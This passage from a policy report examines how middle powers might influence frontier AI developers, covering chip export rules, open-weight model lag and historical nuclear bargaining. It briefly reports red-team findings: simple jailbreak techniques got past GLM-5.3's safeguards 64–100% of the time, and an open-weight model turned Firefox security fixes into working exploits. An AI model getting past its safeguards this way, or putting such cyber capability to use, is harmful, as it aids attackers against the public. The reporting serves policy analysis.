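| South Korea | The privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads from 15 February | DeepSeek changed how it handled data, and downloads resumed on 28 April |
| Germany | Berlin's privacy regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal on 27 June | The two companies had to review the report but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app |

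South Korea got the most concessions from DeepSeek. Its regulator found that the app had, without users' consent, sent their prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped these transfers in April, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their prompts out of training. The evidence that South Korea caused these changes is much stronger than the evidence for Japan's influence in the Sora case, because DeepSeek was responding to the regulator's specific findings.

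The changes were also easy to make, and they affected the app rather than the model, so people who had downloaded the weights would have noticed no difference. The training opt-out may have removed a little data from later models, but there is no sign that DeepSeek retrained R1 or changed its abilities.

DeepSeek had told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. It was more cooperative with the country's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised another product change, this time clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts.

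The bans on using DeepSeek's app on government devices probably cost the company almost no revenue, since the app was free and few officials would have become paying customers. The bans served their purpose of protecting government data.

### Renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia

American rules bar the export of Nvidia's best chips to China, but until November 2026 they did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips over the internet. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) explained that the chips could legally be in Johor, Malaysia, while a customer in Shenzhen used them remotely.

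Malaysia became the main host for Chinese developers. Industry estimates put its data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about half of it serving the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*), though not all of that capacity runs AI chips. *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that ByteDance was the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware belonging to one cloud company there. Other countries also hosted Chinese developers. A White House adviser said in the summer that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

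Malaysia's own controls did little to limit this. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country, a rule it introduced shortly after reports that Washington was planning to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The permit doesn't apply to companies that rent chips remotely, because the chips stay in Malaysia. Teoh notes that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres name their end users. Nvidia had stricter rules about customers. It asked its cloud partners for some information about them and capped the partners' Chinese business at 49%.

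The US government closed most of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main requirements:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.
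- They also need a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the user has its headquarters in the United States.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the US AI chip rule and that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A few days later, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, and six related entities. Megaspeed had denied breaking the rules. Its Malaysian arm had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted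 firms* (2026). Malaysia promptly told operators not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, against about RM38 billion from China. Defying Washington would have put both this American investment and Malaysia's supply of chips at risk. Even so, one former project manager thought that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen".

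The rule is likely to slow Chinese developers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. Middle powers have found the pace of development hardest to influence, but the United States made this decision. The host states mostly made another country's policy easier to enforce, as the Netherlands did with its controls on chip-making machines.

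Before November, Malaysia could have tried to use its position for its own ends, for example by requiring any developer that trained a large model in Johor to accept outside tests. Acting alone, it would probably have lost tenants to Thailand or Indonesia. A joint rule with those two countries and Singapore would have been harder to avoid, since China couldn't supply enough good chips at home. Chinese developers could still have avoided it, though, because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

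The four countries could still ask Washington to make safety testing a condition of its licences. The Commerce Department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. The department would have little reason to refuse for China's sake, though it may prefer to grant few licences on any terms.

### Manus and the move to Singapore

A middle power could gain more control over a Chinese developer by becoming its home state. Singapore seemed to have done this with Manus, whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer, but the case shows how much authority Beijing can keep over a company that moves abroad.

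Manus's parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, then laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singaporean company that summer, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion in late December. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards and blocked the deal in spring 2026 on national security grounds.

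Meta had already completed the purchase, but it complied with China's order to reverse it. From the start of June it kept Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Early investors, including China's Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reports that Manus also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that the company announced on 11 August that it would be independent again.

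Manus had its headquarters in Singapore but still had to follow an order from Beijing. Moving its registered office and jobs did not remove China's hold over people and investors with ties to China. Meta also had a reason to give in, since Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Singapore is not known to have tried to save the deal.

Relocation could still work in some cases. Beijing objected to Manus's sale to an American company but had not stopped its move to Singapore. A company founded abroad, with no earlier Chinese business, would give Beijing less to act against. But a government that hopes to attract a Chinese laboratory now has to expect that Beijing may overrule it on the most important decisions.

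### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI after Seoul

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a safety framework by December 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed.

Embarrassment puts little pressure on a company to keep a promise when journalists and customers at home take little interest in the promise. Chinese developers may also have been reluctant to publish limits on dangerous abilities before their government had set any.

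In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments on testing, security and transparency, drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The text resembles the Seoul commitments in several places, so the Seoul summit may have had some influence on it. That influence is hard to distinguish from the effect of China's own regulation, which already required providers of public chatbots to assess their security. The domestic commitments do not include the Seoul promise to stop development if a risk becomes intolerable.

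The EU may learn more from the formal questions that its AI Office sent to several Chinese firms in August 2026, because it can fine a company that gives misleading answers. But a developer with little European revenue could easily leave the EU market instead.

### States courted by both sides

Competition between the superpowers could give other countries more bargaining power. By October 2026, the two rival groups were the American-led Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched with 28 other founding members. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), said this gives power to "swing countries", because Beijing needs partners to build a coalition that can compete with Washington's.

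The advantage depends on being able to turn down either superpower. Suppose the United States would gain $5 billion from partnering with Norland and China would gain $3 billion. If only the United States is interested, it can offer Norland very little, but if China is interested too, the United States has to offer at least $3 billion to be sure of winning. Norland might do better still by joining both groups, but only if neither superpower objects.

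*The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft State Department letter, leaked in August, warned 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. By October the department was saying publicly that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" if they took a substantive part in rival initiatives.

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in testing this. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founding member of the Chinese organisation three weeks later. Fortune reports that the country signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley", and that it received a record $2.8 billion in Chinese investment in 2025. But the Chinese investment came before Kazakhstan joined either group, and its minerals and cheap electricity would have attracted investors anyway. Belonging to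 both groups may help it keep these benefits, but there is little evidence that membership produced them.

Other countries have hedged without joining both groups. Indonesia belongs to the Chinese group and wants to work with the American one. In September, Saudi Arabia's Humain launched a platform based on a Chinese open-weight model, and the kingdom also has a deal for Nvidia chips. Hedging is easier with models than with hardware. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can close off chip supply chains but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete split.

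In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Leicht anticipated that a middle power could balance between the superpowers if they treat AI mainly as something to sell, but would have to choose a patron if they treat it as a military asset and share it only with trusted partners. The November chip rule moved the United States closer to the second approach. It restricted Singapore, among other countries, even though Singapore belongs to Pax Silica.

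So far, courted states have obtained investment, chips and a place in meetings, none of which required a developer to build its models differently. Singapore, for example, which is considering joining the Chinese organisation, could instead make its membership conditional on Chinese developers letting its AI safety institute test their strongest models a few weeks before they publish the weights. Singapore already has experience of leading joint tests. Beijing wants members and could tell its companies to agree without giving up much. Singapore would have to weigh that against Washington's warning, because if it joined, it could lose its place in Pax Silica and find American chip licences harder to get.

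## Open-weight models and whether the frontier matters

Open-weight models make hedging easier because nobody can take back a model once a country has downloaded it. They may also make influence less worth seeking. If anyone can soon download a model almost as good as the best closed one, countries gain power mainly by using AI well, and influence over frontier companies is worth little. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applied this reasoning to cybersecurity, arguing that open-weight models were catching up too quickly for limits on Anthropic's Mythos to matter much.

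The challenge holds only if open-weight models stay close behind the frontier, developers keep publishing them, countries can run them, and a lag of a few months does little harm. It also requires that access be the only reason to want influence.

### Ding's history of industrial power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which improve many industries but take decades to spread. In his view, the country that spreads them most widely through its economy gains most, even if another country invented them. The usual account is that a country overtakes its rivals by inventing a new industry and dominating it while profits are high.

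In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the time. Ding argues that the United States became the leading economic power because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses used computers more widely.

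Ding's argument suggests that a middle power should spend more on training people to use AI than on building frontier models. But the argument is about economic power over decades. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and didn't pass half until around 1920, so getting a new motor a few months late hardly mattered. A few months could matter much more if leading models speed up their own development. Ding's history also doesn't show who controls a technology's dangers. A country could grow rich by using AI and still have no say in the safeguards of a model that criminals use against it.

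### How researchers measure the frontier gap

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well and counting the time between them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that puts older and newer models on a common scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models, so open-weight models could be further behind the ones that laboratories keep private.

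Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January on its general index. The gap is wider on its cybersecurity index, where Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, though some models' scores came from only a few tests.

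AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months for two open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

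These figures differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI counts to the open-weight model's release, while Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure runs to October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out.

Task length also matters, because a small difference in reliability at each step can become a large one over a long task. A model that completes each step 98% of the time would finish a 32-step attack about 52% of the time, but one that completes each step 95% of the time would finish only about 19% of the time. AISI could not tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they planned poorly.

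Developers also concentrate on different abilities. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of cyber ability, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or the benchmark's questions can end up in the training data by accident.

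The same lag in months also leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about three times as long.

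### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. They combine these two variables into four scenarios.

In the scenario with fast progress and a large gap, the United States has the means and a motive to restrict access to its best models. The Carnegie paper suggests that some middle powers should look for a place in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. The priorities below for the other three scenarios are inferences from the speed of progress and the size of the gap.

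| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Likely priority for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply something the leaders need |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the countries with access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt AI and strengthen defences as quickly as rivals with the same models |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Train people and spread AI through the economy, as Ding recommends |

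Progress is currently fast. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the top score on Epoch AI's general index rose from about 150 in August 2025 to a record 174 in November 2026, set by Claude Fable 5.2. That rise is about three times the average 8-point gap between open and closed models.

The premium depends on the work. Mozilla judges that either kind of model can do tasks that take less than about eight hours. But Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

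For routine office work, the present is closest to Transform or Die. Cybersecurity is closer to Chokepoint World, as the American cut-off of foreign users in June showed. The premium could also grow more generally if November's chip rule slows the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open weights.

### When a few months matter

The defenders who received Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, became free to download about four months later. A country that relies on open-weight models gets each new one at the same time as criminals do, so its defenders have no such head start.

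Even a few days can matter. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. In a war, an army could do lasting damage with a better model even if its enemy caught up a month later.

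Leicht predicts that small differences between models will decide which firms win customers. This best fits markets like high-frequency trading, where firms already pay heavily to save microseconds. Most work is less competitive. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes would lose little by using a model from last summer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work. Ding's argument is strongest for such work.

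### Free weights still need chips

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to meet demand, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). A country that downloads a popular model faces the same problem if people across its economy want to use it. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, just storing them would fill the memory of 14 H100 chips. Any middle-power government could afford the chips for one copy, but a national service would need many copies.

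Smaller models require much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. A country short of chips can therefore use smaller models if it accepts a longer lag behind the frontier.

Running its own copies of open-weight models protects a country from an overnight cut-off like the one in June, but the country still depends on chip suppliers. Its chips eventually wear out, and most of the replacements would come from American companies.

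### The supply could stop

Publishing weights is a business decision that a developer can reverse. Krywko says publishing helps Moonshot spread its models far more widely than its own limited compute would allow. A developer with enough chips and paying customers would have less reason to publish. Alibaba publishes many models but has offered others, including Qwen3-Max, only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. Leicht warns that China might stop publishing its best models once other countries depend on them. Washington could also restrict these models, though according to Mozilla it debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against one.

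If developers stopped publishing open-weight models, countries would keep the ones they already had but fall another month behind the frontier each month. Middle powers could publish their own models. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Projects like this can preserve a basic supply of open models, but they do not keep a country near the frontier.

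Many open-weight developers stay close to the leaders by fast following, which means copying methods that have already worked elsewhere. One way to do this is distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation requires access to those answers, so the leaders could widen the gap by detecting and blocking bulk copying, or by keeping their best models private.

Fast following may also become too expensive. Leicht notes that if its cost stays at a fixed share of what the leaders spend, while most revenue goes to the leaders, followers will lose more and more money. Suppose following costs a tenth as much as leading. If the leader's spending rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, the follower's rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, even if it has no new customers. Interconnects adds that closed laboratories may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from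 their users.

### Who chooses the safeguards

Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Zhipu took less care with GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result with the previous version, which refused none of the offensive cyber or dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

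A government that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it or add filters for its own hospitals and ministries, but it can't change the copies that other people use. It also can't easily check what data the model was trained on. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included full details of the training data.

### What open weights do to a state's influence

Open-weight models can make a state's threats more believable, because they offer the kind of substitute that Norland's hospitals lacked. If an open-weight model cut the cost of a ban from $400 million to $200 million, Norland would again lose less by carrying out the ban than by backing down. Chatham House argues that open models help countries hedge between suppliers, but only if those countries have the expertise and purchasing rules to switch.

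However, the same competition means the developer would lose less from a ban. If the developer made $300 million a year in Norland, it would accept $80 million of testing only if it thought the chance of a ban was above 27%. If competition cut that profit to $150 million, the chance would have to be above 53%. A ban might also push Norland's users towards a model with weaker safeguards.

Open weights also prevent a state from getting a flaw fixed for every user by reporting it to the developer. When AISI reported flaws in ChatGPT's safeguards, OpenAI could correct them for all users at once, but neither a developer nor a government can do that after the developer publishes a model's weights.

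The best time to ask for safeguards is therefore before the weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Outside testers could have used those 12 days to look for dangerous abilities, but Moonshot would have had to agree to delay publication if they found any.

Influence over closed developers is still useful because it gives defenders time. In cybersecurity, current measures suggest that open-weight models trail the best closed model by about four to seven months, after which similar abilities are available without its safeguards. Anthropic's partners found their 10,000 vulnerabilities in about the same amount of time, though Uren is right that limits on closed models cannot last. To protect people for longer, a middle power would also have to influence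 the few companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, most of which are Chinese.

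## How secondary powers shaped nuclear policy

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of a dangerous technology that two superpowers dominated. Other states helped build the first bomb, campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, bargained over the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and controlled supplies of uranium. They often changed the rules but had very little effect on the size of the superpowers' arsenals. AI differs in that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, while nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which governments can count and guard.

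### Britain and Canada in the wartime bomb project

Britain had its largest effect on nuclear weapons by giving information away, before it had bargained for anything. In July 1941 a British scientific panel, the MAUD Committee, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Its report helped to persuade American science officials, and then President Roosevelt, to begin a full programme. The United States would probably have built the bomb without the report, but later.

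As the American programme grew, it needed British help less. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, worried that Britain's research was "a dwindling asset". According to the historian Andrew Brown, American reluctance to admit British scientists soon proved him right.

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in August 1943. Under the terms reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. Britain also got two of the six seats on the committee that oversaw the work, while the United States got three and Canada got one. In return, Churchill gave up any commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

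Canada gained a say in nuclear policy by contributing materials and laboratories. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012) describes how a mine near Great Bear Lake supplied uranium, a refinery in Ontario processed ore from several countries, and British, Canadian and French scientists designed a reactor in Montreal.

Britain's veto over the use of the atomic bomb had no visible effect. In July 1945 the British government consented to the bomb's use against Japan without asking for anything in return.

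The promises about peacetime were weaker still. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both countries decided to end it. State Department records show that when Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this agreement and had to ask the British for one. President Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. But when Britain asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* by the American official Gordon Arneson.

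The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) then made most sharing illegal. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so it passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. As in June 2026, having helped the United States in the past did not protect an ally.

### Why the United States shared again in 1958

Britain continued alone, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and President Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Act. A *New York Times* report reprinted in Papers Past said the administration made this decision with Sputnik's "indirect assistance". Congress did so on 2 July 1958, and Britain and the United States signed a broad agreement the next day.

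Eisenhower (1958) approved the agreement in *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom*, noting Britain's "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The amended Act allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with allies that had made such progress. In *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom*, Eisenhower (1958) also argued that it was wasteful for allies to solve problems that their friends had already solved.

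Canada, West Germany, the Netherlands and others received more restricted agreements than Britain, according to an official history in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD. Canada, like Britain, had helped to build the first bomb, but it had no weapons of its own, so Britain's own programme seems to have mattered more than its wartime service. American secrecy could no longer prevent a British bomb, so the United States had less to lose by sharing.

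Britain never regained its veto. In December 1950 Truman told Clement Attlee, the prime minister, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but he refused to put this in writing. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* records that American officials later asked the British to delete the remark from their minutes. The British kept it in their own files but removed it from the copy they gave the Americans.

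Britain gained more say over American nuclear weapons based on its own soil. *A matter of joint decision* traces the origins of a June 1958 agreement on how the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain. Those bases gave Washington a reason to accept a procedure it would not accept for its whole arsenal.

### Ireland's resolutions at the United Nations

Ireland had no nuclear industry, no important supplies to withhold and far less weight than a middle power. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, nevertheless proposed what became the basic bargain of the NPT in October 1958: countries with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others, and countries without them would not make them.

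The main obstacle was NATO, because the United States was considering ways to share control of nuclear weapons with its allies and Aiken's proposal threatened those plans. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* recounts how he withdrew his first draft and settled for a vote on one paragraph about the danger of more nuclear states. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. Even so, America's UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, warned that the idea had "great appeal" and would be hard to oppose in public (O'Driscoll, 2025, *‘A real bell ringer in international politics’*).

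Aiken returned with a resolution every year. In November 1960 the State Department urged NATO governments not to support that year's resolution, according to a declassified telegram in the National Security Archive. President Kennedy's administration was more sympathetic. By October 1961 American diplomats were ready to vote for the latest resolution if Ireland amended it, according to another telegram in the archive (National Security Archive, 1961).

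The General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution in December 1961, but Ireland gave up a lot to get that vote. It worded the text to avoid the question of NATO's nuclear sharing, and its delegate told American officials that inspections would apply only to countries without nuclear weapons.

The resolution became the starting point for the treaty. The American negotiator Bunn (2003) recalls in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the United States based its first draft, in 1962, on the resolution. The superpowers then argued for years over NATO. In the eventual compromise, the United States gave up a plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet, and the Soviet Union accepted American weapons in West Germany as long as they stayed under American control. Alberque (2017) shows that the two countries wrote the central articles so that NATO's existing arrangements could continue.

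Both superpowers had their own reasons to want a treaty. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2020) explains that the United States feared a nuclear-armed ally could drag it into a war. After China's first test in 1964, the Soviet Union realised that several nuclear states might soon lie on its borders. These fears would probably have produced some treaty even without Ireland. Aiken's campaign most likely hastened it and supplied a bargain both sides already knew.

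### What other states won in the treaty

The superpowers could write the treaty alone, but it would fail if the countries most able to build bombs refused to sign. VCDNP lists Australia, Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and India among the countries that could have built them within ten years. An official history released by the State Department covers nine states, including West Germany, Italy and Japan, in a chapter called "Problem Countries".

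| Subject | What the other states wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Little interference and no industrial spying | Routine checks limited mainly to declared materials and sites |
| Peaceful use | Access to civilian nuclear technology | A right to use it and a promise of help |
| Disarmament | Firm duties on the nuclear powers | A promise to negotiate, with no deadline |
| Duration | A chance to reconsider | A 25-year term, followed by a decision on extending it |

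West Germany, Japan and Italy had large civilian nuclear industries. According to the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that carries out the inspections, they feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets, and wanted the nuclear powers to open their civilian plants to inspection too. Many West European states delayed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until they were satisfied with the inspection rules. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) describes how three nuclear powers volunteered some of their civilian plants for inspection. Members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, were allowed to negotiate as a group.

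These concessions benefited the countries that bargained for them, but they made the inspections worse at finding secret programmes. Inspectors spent most of their effort on Canada, West Germany and Japan, which by the 1980s seemed unlikely to build weapons. Iraq meanwhile hid its programme at undeclared sites until after the 1991 Gulf War.

The treaty's disarmament article, Article VI, fell far short of what most non-nuclear states wanted, according to the Acronym Institute. But they could not have got even that without threatening to stay out of the treaty. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999) writes in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that without the article, these states would have refused to renounce nuclear weapons.

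The Non-Proliferation Treaty's limited term gave non-nuclear states a second chance to bargain. Italy, West Germany and others had insisted on the limit because they were unsure the treaty would work. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely, and as one concession the United States promised to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests. Countries finished negotiating the ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, after the other states had already agreed to the extension.

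India's refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries could stay out of it. Its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, wanted to keep the ability to build a bomb because of China and Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

West Germany could credibly threaten to refuse the treaty because refusing would have done it little harm. It could leave the treaty unratified, so E in the earlier inequality was small. L was large for the superpowers, especially the Soviet Union, because a treaty without West Germany would have missed one of its main targets. A Dutch ban on chip-making machines would also do great damage, but carrying it out would hurt the Netherlands much more than waiting would have hurt West Germany.

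### Uranium and the suppliers' group

Uranium gave Britain leverage over the United States after 1946, but Marshall Plan aid gave the United States more. The two countries were splitting new ore equally, most of it from the Belgian Congo, and Britain had built up a stock of about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme was running short. In November 1947 Senator Arthur Vandenberg threatened to attach conditions to Marshall Plan aid for Britain unless it gave up both its veto over the bomb and much of its uranium. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records the threat.

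British negotiators arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of the stock, but they went home midway through the talks to consult ministers and returned ready to agree. Lovett (1948) told Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* that the United States would get all the Congo's production for two years and that the veto was gone. Britain received a limited exchange of information, which Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor".

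Britain could have slowed the American programme by keeping its uranium, but this threat failed because of R in the inequality. Britain needed American money to rebuild and American bombs for its defence against the Soviet Union.

Canada later chose to stop supplying nuclear weapons programmes. Between 1959 and 1964 it sold the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium. In 1965 it decided to export nuclear materials only for peaceful purposes. But American demand for military uranium had already slowed by 1959. The policy kept Canadian material out of future weapons but did not force the United States to build fewer.

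Suppliers had more success restricting third countries. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, West Germany and Japan then began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The superpowers listened to the other five because a buyer they refused could turn to another supplier. The superpowers could not count on the five to cooperate. In 1954, according to the National Security Archive (2019), American officials tried to stop West Germany from selling Brazil a centrifuge for enriching uranium. In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology despite American objections. France and West Germany also resisted a rule requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites to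 inspection, and the group did not adopt it until 1992.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so in theory even small members can block a change. In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India from its export rules. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for conditions, but they gave way after heavy American lobbying and an Indian statement repeating its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

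### Why the arsenals kept growing

The superpowers had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads between them when the NPT opened for signature in 1968. By the peak of the Cold War they had between 60,000 and 80,000, according to figures Timerbaev cites. At the treaty's review conferences, other states complained that the nuclear powers had not kept their promise to disarm. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* records that the United States and the Soviet Union responded by calling their first arms-limitation agreements considerable progress.

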